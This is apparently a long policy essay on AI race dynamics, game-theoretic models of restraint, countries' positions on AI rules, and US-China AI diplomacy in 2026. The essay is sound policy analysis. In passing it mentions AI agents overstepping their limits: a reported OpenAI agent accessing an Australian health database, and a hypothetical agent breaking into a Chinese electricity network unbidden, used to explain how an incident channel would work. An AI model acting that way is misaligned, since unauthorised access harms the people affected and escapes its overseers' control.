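If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much skill counts relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

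Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes less when a rival is close. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

Later work suggests that openness between rivals can help, though the earlier finding seems to count against it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to the current state of play. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if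 firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The two models disagree because their players can do different things with the information. Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so news of a close rival can only tempt them to lower it. Firms in the later model can respond to each other's moves. An agreement would therefore benefit most from prompt news that a party has broken a limit, and less from regular updates on who is ahead. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a test that shows whether an AI model is under a limit also shows how capable it is.

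Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot resume once they stop, each suspecting that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early works again.

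The 2013 model also limits how bad a disaster can be, since at full enmity it is no worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues removed that limit and modeled two states choosing between pausing and racing, where racing carried a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found versions of the three situations in the worked example, and a fourth that arises when the states are unequal. In the fourth, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. American restraint could lead China to race in this way if Beijing worried less about losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be limited room for a stable mutual pause at present, but in their model that room grows when winning brings a smaller advantage.

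All these models assume that the danger is real and that both players understand the rules. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the world, but it does help show what to investigate.

### Is it really a race?

Some critics reject the premise that the US and China are racing for global dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one who calls this story largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. On this view, the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them based in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says more cautiously that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

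The public evidence that officials believed in a race is stronger for the United States than for China. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines* reported that, in private, President Biden's senior officials always came back to keeping China from winning. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but a company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants.

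The story of an AI race can also be useful to the people who tell it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes it as a political tool that weakens regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. In 2025, for instance, Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by imposing "European-style regulations" on its developers.

If the critics are right, it matters a great deal which game the two countries are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that this could happen, because China may feel compelled to compete if the American account takes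 hold.

A race among American companies would also be easier to stop, because one government has authority over all of them. The companies say they would accept some restraint. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements fit an assurance game, but they don't commit the companies to anything, and critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

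### From two countries to two hundred

Free riding is another problem when many countries are involved. A country can stay out of an agreement and still enjoy the safety its members provide. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. He started from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

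Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to hold back. A country that holds back gives up 3.5 points, and every country, including that one, gains 1 point. A country acting alone would therefore lose 2.5 points overall by holding back, so none does. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 points.

A coalition of four is stable. Each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the remaining three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from restraint, so they would abandon it and the country that left would get nothing. Each member therefore does better by staying.

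A coalition of five is unstable. Each member gets 1.5, but a country that leaves gets 4 without restraining itself. It can count on the other four to continue because they still gain from restraint. The same reasoning applies to any larger coalition, up to all ten countries. The world ends up with four countries getting 0.5 each and six free riders getting 4 each, for a total of 26, when full cooperation would have brought 65.

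In Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the number of countries in a stable coalition is generally the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each country. Agreements therefore keep the most members when they achieve the least. For example, if each country's restraint costs it 9.5 and brings every country a benefit of 1, all ten countries will stay in, but full cooperation is worth only 0.5 to each of them.

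Barrett also found that the coalition above would be no larger if every country always kept its treaty promises, because countries could still refuse to sign. Inspection has the same limitation, since it only helps enforce promises that countries have already made. A treaty must also give outsiders a reason to join, as the ozone treaty did by restricting trade with non-members.

Barrett's exact numbers are less reliable than the basic insight. The model treats all countries as identical. Economists have since shown that a large coalition can be stable under other patterns of costs and benefits, even when much is at stake. A laboratory experiment also provided very limited support for two of the theory's main predictions.

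AI also differs from pollution in ways that make agreement easier. Few states have frontier companies, so most governments could accept a limit on frontier AI without giving up much. Restraint by the United States and China would matter most, and in Barrett's model two countries can always sustain full cooperation. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model on similar grounds.

But a third country could still free ride. If the two leaders accepted a strict limit, another state could invite their companies and researchers to work there without one, and a stricter limit would make that offer more attractive. The damage could also be greater than in Barrett's model, where a country that stays out only fails to add its share of the benefit. A single uncontrolled AI system might cancel out the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The country that hosted it would also be in danger, so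 its position would be riskier than an ordinary free rider's.

### Promises that are easy to keep

Even a prisoner's dilemma is easier to manage when states face the same choice repeatedly. In the worked example at L = 10, suppose each state limits every year until the other races, and then races for ever. A state that cheats gets 7 instead of 6 in the first year, a gain of 1, but then gets 1 instead of 6 every year after that, a loss of 5 each year. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off unless it cares very little about the future.

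The threat of later punishment deters cheating only if the other state notices it and can still respond. A year of racing in AI might produce a lasting lead or a disaster, after which it would be too late to punish anyone. The threat is therefore less reassuring for AI than for tariffs, which a government can raise again next month.

Even so, states mostly keep their treaty promises. Some legal scholars concluded that punishment hardly matters, and that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states may choose promises that are easy to keep. They compared this with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces.

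One measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one illustration, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut these by 5% holds if each country can punish a violation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

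The historical evidence fits reasonably well. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, left room for total warheads to rise by 50 to 70%. In trade, by contrast, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. The World Trade Organization made it much harder for a country to block a ruling against itself. But depth is hard to measure, as Downs and colleagues admit, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

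The same caution applies to AI commitments, because developers could keep the Paris Declaration's qualified promise on outside testing without changing their plans. A better test of a commitment is whether a company has delayed, changed or cancelled anything because of it.

### Why a longer future can delay agreement

The games above offer only one way to cooperate. In reality, states could adopt many possible limits, and they disagree about which to choose. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) therefore splits the problem into two stages, in which states first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them.

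Agreements are easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, but they are also harder to reach. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more to gain by holding out for better ones, and another year of delay is a smaller loss by comparison.

In Fearon's model, states that care more about the future can take longer to agree. Suppose two states are choosing between two deals, and each deal is worth 0.6 a year to the state that prefers it and 0.4 a year to the other. Until they agree, each state loses 0.5 a year. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is a little over a year when they discount the future by 10% a year, and about five and a half years when they discount it by only 2%. These inputs are illustrative, and the model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately.

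Greater fear of going without a deal shortens the wait for one. If each state's annual loss from having no deal rises from 0.5 to 2, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate falls to about five months. But one state may lose less than the other, and Fearon treats that state as more powerful because it is less willing to accept terms that favour the other side. A government that wants a good deal on AI therefore has a reason to sound less worried than it is, which makes it harder to reach the shared estimate of danger that would help both sides.

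Fearon adds that states have little reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that no deal can be enforced. They may hold out indefinitely or sign a deal they do not intend to keep. Slow and bitter talks can therefore be a better sign than quick ones, because states seldom bargain hard over terms they expect nobody to enforce.

For frontier AI, a freeze on each country's computing power at its present level would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling for the United States and China could let China catch up. Both governments might prefer either deal to an uncontrolled race and still spend years arguing over which to adopt. Regular renegotiation, which some international agreements provide for, would lower the stakes of the first deal. A state that expects a deal to last only five years has less reason to hold out for better terms, but it also has less to lose by cheating near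 the end.

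## What do different countries want from AI rules?

Most governments want some protection from AI and a share of its benefits, but they rank these goals differently and disagree even more about who should write the rules. Many more governments now raise the subject at the United Nations. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

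Two meetings in 2026 allow a fairly direct comparison of positions: the UN Dialogue in July and the Security Council meeting of 23 September.

| | UN Dialogue, July 2026 | Security Council, 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wider use of AI, economic growth, deployment that preserves liberty | No "drift toward global governance"; rapid progress is no reason to pause |
| China | Joint statement with the Group of 77: development first, with the UN at the centre | UN as the main channel, open-source models, no exclusive blocs |
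| EU (July), France (September) | A credible scientific baseline; no race to the bottom | Capabilities should not outrun people's ability to control them; states should write rules within the UN |
| Developing countries | Group of 77: computing, skills, finance, freedom to set national policy | Pakistan: slowing AI must not become "gatekeeping"; Liberia: the Council should act before a collapse |

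### What each group seeks and fears

The United States wants to keep its technological lead and spread American technology, and it refuses central international control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected such control at the Security Council in two successive years. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* paraphrases his 2025 message as saying that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. President Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

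The United States has proposed an alternative to global AI governance. At a summit in June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", which he described as contributing to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies, without trying to build every layer of the technology at home (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Thirty-four other countries signed a joint statement with the United States on this pro-growth approach.

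The administration has also responded to the risks. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The administration apparently wants to manage the risks on its own, on terms it can change.

China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with more say for developing countries. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI products, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). He was at least partly complaining about the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Just Security's comparison of the two countries' 2025 AI plans describes China's emphasis on multilateralism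 as a direct response to those controls. Fu also encouraged open-source AI, which would help poorer countries as well as Chinese companies, since those companies publish many of the strongest open models.

China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it around the time of a conference in Shanghai a year later. In September, Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from a regulator of frontier models. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure. That is in some tension with China's support for the UN as the main channel, although states often use a small organisation to prepare positions for a larger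 one.

Many governments avoid choosing between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chips and AI supply chains, in June. Its president attended the Shanghai conference in July, according to the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026). El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue, also joined Pax Silica.

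The European Union already has binding law, the AI Act, and fears that its companies will bear costs that competitors elsewhere avoid, so Roberto Viola, who spoke for it in Geneva, warned against a race to the bottom. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the French foreign minister urged states at the Security Council to set rules together within the UN. But the EU's own commitment has weakened a little, since it has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

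Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but little or no frontier AI industry, mostly want common standards and warning of danger. They don't agree on how binding the standards should be:

- Britain has moved towards regulation. In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations record. A year later the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that countries would get AI's large benefits only with regulatory measures in place.
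- Canada has signed both the Paris Declaration and the Council of Europe convention, so it accepts voluntary promises on frontier AI and, in principle, binding duties on human rights.
- Japan points to the voluntary Hiroshima code and plans to host a summit of its own.
- Finland and Norway launched the September call for control of frontier models, which asks for independent evaluation, testing before deployment and a study of a possible international institution.
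- Türkiye wants a UN convention on AI, the most formal of these proposals.

Australia has a particular reason for concern. Its foreign minister's *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025) gave faked content as its main example of danger. On the day of the 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A country can therefore suffer from a frontier company's mistakes even if it has no such company of its own.

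Developing countries want the means to build and adapt AI, and a part in writing its rules. The Group of 77 (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". In its July statement, the group asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, as well as technology transfer, voluntary funding, and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. These countries reject a governance system designed only by those that already have the technology. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

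Countries that fear depending on foreign AI have some reason to. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. A hospital or ministry abroad that relied on one of them would have had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

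### Which risks come first?

Official statements partly support the common view that rich countries prioritize AI safety while poorer ones care about access. Both the Group of 77 and the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) put development first on behalf of the global South. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, went further and told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

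Other developing countries took the danger more seriously. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, treated calls to slow frontier AI as a serious proposal but objected that slowing down could let a few countries or companies control access (Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026)). Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that it could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, though he also warned against excessive regulation (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)).

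Rich countries also disagree with each other. The United States, the richest large economy, is the most prominent opponent of global controls, so a country's wealth doesn't reliably predict whether it wants them.

In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This is only limited evidence that these regions disagree about safety rules, because people can be excited about AI and still want it regulated, just as they can look forward to a new medicine and still want a regulator to test it.

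In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. This suggests that much of the disagreement may be between governments and the other people who follow AI policy, and less of it between rich and poor countries. But the submissions may not be representative, because participants chose whether to write in. The published ranking also does not separate rich governments from poor ones.

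The claim is therefore about half right. Most developing-country governments put access ahead of safety, but few dismiss safety. The Group of 77 called transparency, accountability and human oversight "essential" and added that countries need concrete support to put them into practice.

A bargain looks possible because one agreement can cover several risks. Countries can adopt shared tests for biological misuse and still train more engineers in Dhaka or Kinshasa. Governments that see precaution itself as the main danger are harder to satisfy. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to "regulate preemptively", and more money for training would not address that objection.

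### Who should decide?

Countries disagree most sharply over who should have authority. The United States wants national governments to decide and cooperate through voluntary partnerships. China and the Group of 77 want the UN to have the central role. Russia's position falls between the two. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should set controls at national level, and that talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. India stressed the right of each nation to shape its own AI ecosystem.

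Countries differ less over the powers they want an international body to have than their speeches suggest. The Group of 77 wants a UN that connects evidence, money and expertise, with "full respect for national sovereignty" and room for national policy. It did not ask for an authority that could order a country to stop training a model. Fu spoke of coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards, and of a framework with broad consensus. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, which is a weaker position than asking for inspectors in Chinese data centres.

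The United States rejects a strong central authority, but its main opponents in this debate have not clearly asked for one. Governments could keep control of their own companies and still agree to use comparable tests and notify each other of serious incidents, neither of which requires a world regulator.

Such an arrangement would not settle who gets a vote. If the United States and China agreed limits that other states could only accept, Barbados and South Africa would get what they said they didn't want. If all 193 UN members had to agree on each technical limit, a few of them could delay it for years. Instead, all states could set the aims, while a smaller group that includes the main developers works out the tests. That would probably satisfy more governments than either extreme, but those outside the smaller group would need a real chance to object.

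The US government's present position rules out even some small steps toward cooperation. It regards international dialogue as a possible route to global governance, so it has a reason to resist steps that could lead there. A written guarantee that a new body could not license models might help, but no compromise is possible between having a binding central authority and refusing to have one.

### Who pays and who gains?

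Money and technology are the best basis for a deal. Developing countries want computing power, training and finance. Countries worried about frontier AI want every country to adopt common safeguards, including those that do not build the models. Most developing countries could accept limits on frontier training and lose little, since they have no company that would have to stop. Richer countries could provide things in return for their participation that also make the world safer, such as testing centres and better defences against cyberattacks.

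Some developing countries also have minerals to offer in return for what they want. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked a role in writing AI rules to Africa's critical minerals and called for more of the processing to happen on the continent. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made a similar link, mentioning cobalt. Minerals give a country less leverage than advanced chips do when buyers can find other suppliers.

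The current offers do not match the requests very well. After the June summit, the US State Department announced funding for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a system to speed chips and minerals through Panama's ports. That helps supply-chain trade more than it helps a university that cannot afford computing time. China's action plan from Shanghai is closer to the Group of 77's list because its eight areas include computing and open ecosystems, though so far it is only a plan.

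Besides money, countries face a conflict between keeping powerful models safe and avoiding dependence on foreign companies. A company can let people abroad use a powerful model through the internet while it watches for misuse, and withdraw access later. This is safer in some respects, but the 18 days in June show why a foreign government might not trust the arrangement. An open-weight model removes both that dependence and the developer's control. The Group of 77 expects the next divide to concern "the capacity to shape technology", so paying for subscriptions to American models would not settle the matter.

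A workable compromise would probably restrict models according to how dangerous they are. Countries could freely receive and adapt models below an agreed level of capability, and get protected access to stronger ones through several suppliers or a shared facility. They would then disagree about where to set that level. Dar's warning about gatekeeping applies here, because a limit that rises with the leaders' progress could keep everyone else permanently behind.

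Campaign groups in the Global South go further than their governments. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes a joint statement in which two coalitions argued that AI development has consolidated "neocolonial structures" and objected to the dominance of both American and Chinese corporations. Cheaper access to those corporations' products would not address this complaint and might make it worse.

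### What stays outside the rules?

Military AI is the main area excluded from the UN Dialogue, the UN Panel and the Council of Europe convention. The EU's AI Act, the strictest major AI law, also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Limiting the rules to civilian AI makes agreement easier, since no government has to expose its weapons programmes to discuss chatbots or company safeguards. It also leaves a large gap, because a general-purpose model that writes software for a bank can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A state could move its riskiest work into a defence programme to avoid the rules, and its rivals would suspect it of doing so even if it had not.

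The major powers intend to use AI in their armed forces. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called military use an "irreversible trend" in June (Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026)). The same month, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that listed adoption first among its four aims. It also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so an American company that tried to set its own limits on military use could lose its government contracts.

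Countries' aims conflict on general military use because each power wants the advantage for itself and less of it for its rivals. A narrower agreement is more plausible on uses that frighten everyone, or on bans that apply to someone other than the countries agreeing to them. Fu told the Security Council that humans must always keep the final decision over military AI, and he called for joint action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse it. Pakistan, a nuclear power, argued in November that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, and Guterres made the same demand (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)).

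A rule about human decisions would still need careful wording. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is formally in control, but may not exercise much judgement. Pakistan's ambassador also warned that current wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, which a rule on nuclear launches would not address.

### Deals that have to pass at home

Even when governments' aims are compatible, their negotiators can sign only what they can get accepted at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other with people in their own country who can block a deal, such as legislators, ministries and powerful industries. Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries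 can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

The voting rule for approving treaties can by itself decide whether two countries reach an agreement. The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can block a treaty. In a hypothetical example, possible AI treaties are rated from 0 to 10 by strictness, and a foreign parliament will reject anything below 3. In the US Senate, 55 of the 100 members would accept a treaty as strict as 4, but only a treaty at 2 or below would win 67 votes. A treaty at 3 or 4 could pass in both countries if the Senate needed only a simple majority, but under the two-thirds rule no treaty can.

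A clear majority in the Senate has often not been enough to approve a treaty. In 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the required two-thirds. The Obama administration had said the convention required no change to American law. A treaty that limited some of the country's most valuable companies would face much more opposition.

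The frontier-AI proposals in Congress give some idea of current support for AI rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside companies, is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

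These proposals show that some legislators want binding rules, but they are not evidence of anything close to the 67 votes a treaty needs in a full Senate. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Public worry about AI does not translate directly into votes, because senators also listen to companies in their states and to colleagues who fear falling behind China.

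A president can avoid the treaty vote by making an executive agreement, which needs no separate approval when it rests on powers the president already has. This is the easiest route but also the least secure for a process meant to last decades, because a later president can usually withdraw just as easily. Congress can also approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, which needs majorities in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

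Putnam also argues that a negotiator with a small win-set, meaning few possible deals would be approved at home, can demand better terms by pointing to a hostile legislature. American diplomats can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a strict treaty. Chinese diplomats can make this argument less convincingly because the Communist Party controls the legislature that approves treaties, but a treaty China signs is also less likely to be rejected at home. A small win-set stops being an advantage if both sides demand too much and reach no deal.

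Other governments have to consider whether a country that signs an agreement will ratify it. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a government makes a promise in good faith and cannot get it ratified. Delay is a milder form of the problem, and it also happens outside the United States. In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked the British government when it would ratify the Council of Europe convention, which it had signed nearly two years earlier (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

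The first obstacle in Washington is currently the administration, which doesn't want such a treaty. The Senate vote would matter more under a president who wanted one. By then, domestic law could have changed what senators are willing to accept. If Congress had already required outside evaluation of frontier models for its own reasons, a treaty with the same requirement would cost American companies little extra, and their strongest argument would be for making foreign competitors follow it too.

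## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to American officials, they also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in other military decisions. These commitments are non-binding, and the official wording is only a few sentences long. The two countries have not agreed on any limits on what their companies may build.

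### From Geneva to Washington

The talks began under President Biden. The two governments recognised the need for them in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Chinese officials saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done.

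The clearest result came that November in Lima, where Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow, since AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or suggest targets. Neither side can check whether the other keeps it.

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived them. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

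The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. They kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Four days later, just before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that China agreed with him. Xi then stood next to him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) took this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy did not match its public posture. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel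 for incidents.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

The White House published its version late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Each version has three sentences on AI, and the two passages are nearly identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Sentence | White House | Chinese government | What both leave undefined |
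|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" | Who takes part, what the subject covers, whether talks should lead to limits |
| 2. The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Place, agenda, how often to meet afterwards |
| 3. The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel, when it opens |

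The American and Chinese versions differ most visibly in their name for AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version never uses the term. When reporters asked about this, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respects the American choice of term, but did not say China would adopt it (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

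The difference hardly matters in a dialogue, where diplomats can treat the two terms as synonyms, but it would matter in an agreement with real duties. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities, and no incident so far would count under that definition. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

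"By November" and "in November" also differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

AI is seventh of the eight outcomes on China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The document also includes a separate promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. That promise does not mention AI, so it is unclear which channel an officer would use if, for example, an AI-guided drone strayed towards the other side's ships.

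### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed there differ more than accounts of their Washington meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The evidence for this is thin, because the phrase does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting or in Bessent's televised remarks the next day. It is also unclear what the guardrails would be.

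AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first wording would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second might let the drone choose alone once a person had ordered the operation.

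The Chinese account, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent could still be right, because governments leave things out of these accounts and China's UN ambassador had already told the Security Council that humans must keep the final decision over military AI. But the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is better documented because both governments published it. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

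It is also uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place, since there is no public report of a separate meeting or of a cancellation. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for that month.

The most likely explanation is that officials held the meeting as part of the summit. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen. On 10 November he said the summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He Lifeng, who had represented China in September, attended the summit. If the officials exchanged testing methods there, they have not published anything about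 it.

### How an incident channel works

Some commentators have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was in fact a teleprinter link, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline carried text because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

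The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was intervening in the war.

An AI channel would have a similar purpose. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, and nobody ordered it to. Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack. The two governments have not published a procedure, but a working channel would probably need something like these steps:

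1. The company discovers the break-in and tells the US government.
2. An American official decides whether it is serious enough to report. Bessent has mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace as risks the two sides should discuss, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.
3. A duty officer sends a written message over a secure line, saying what happened, that nobody ordered it, and how to recognise the agent's activity.
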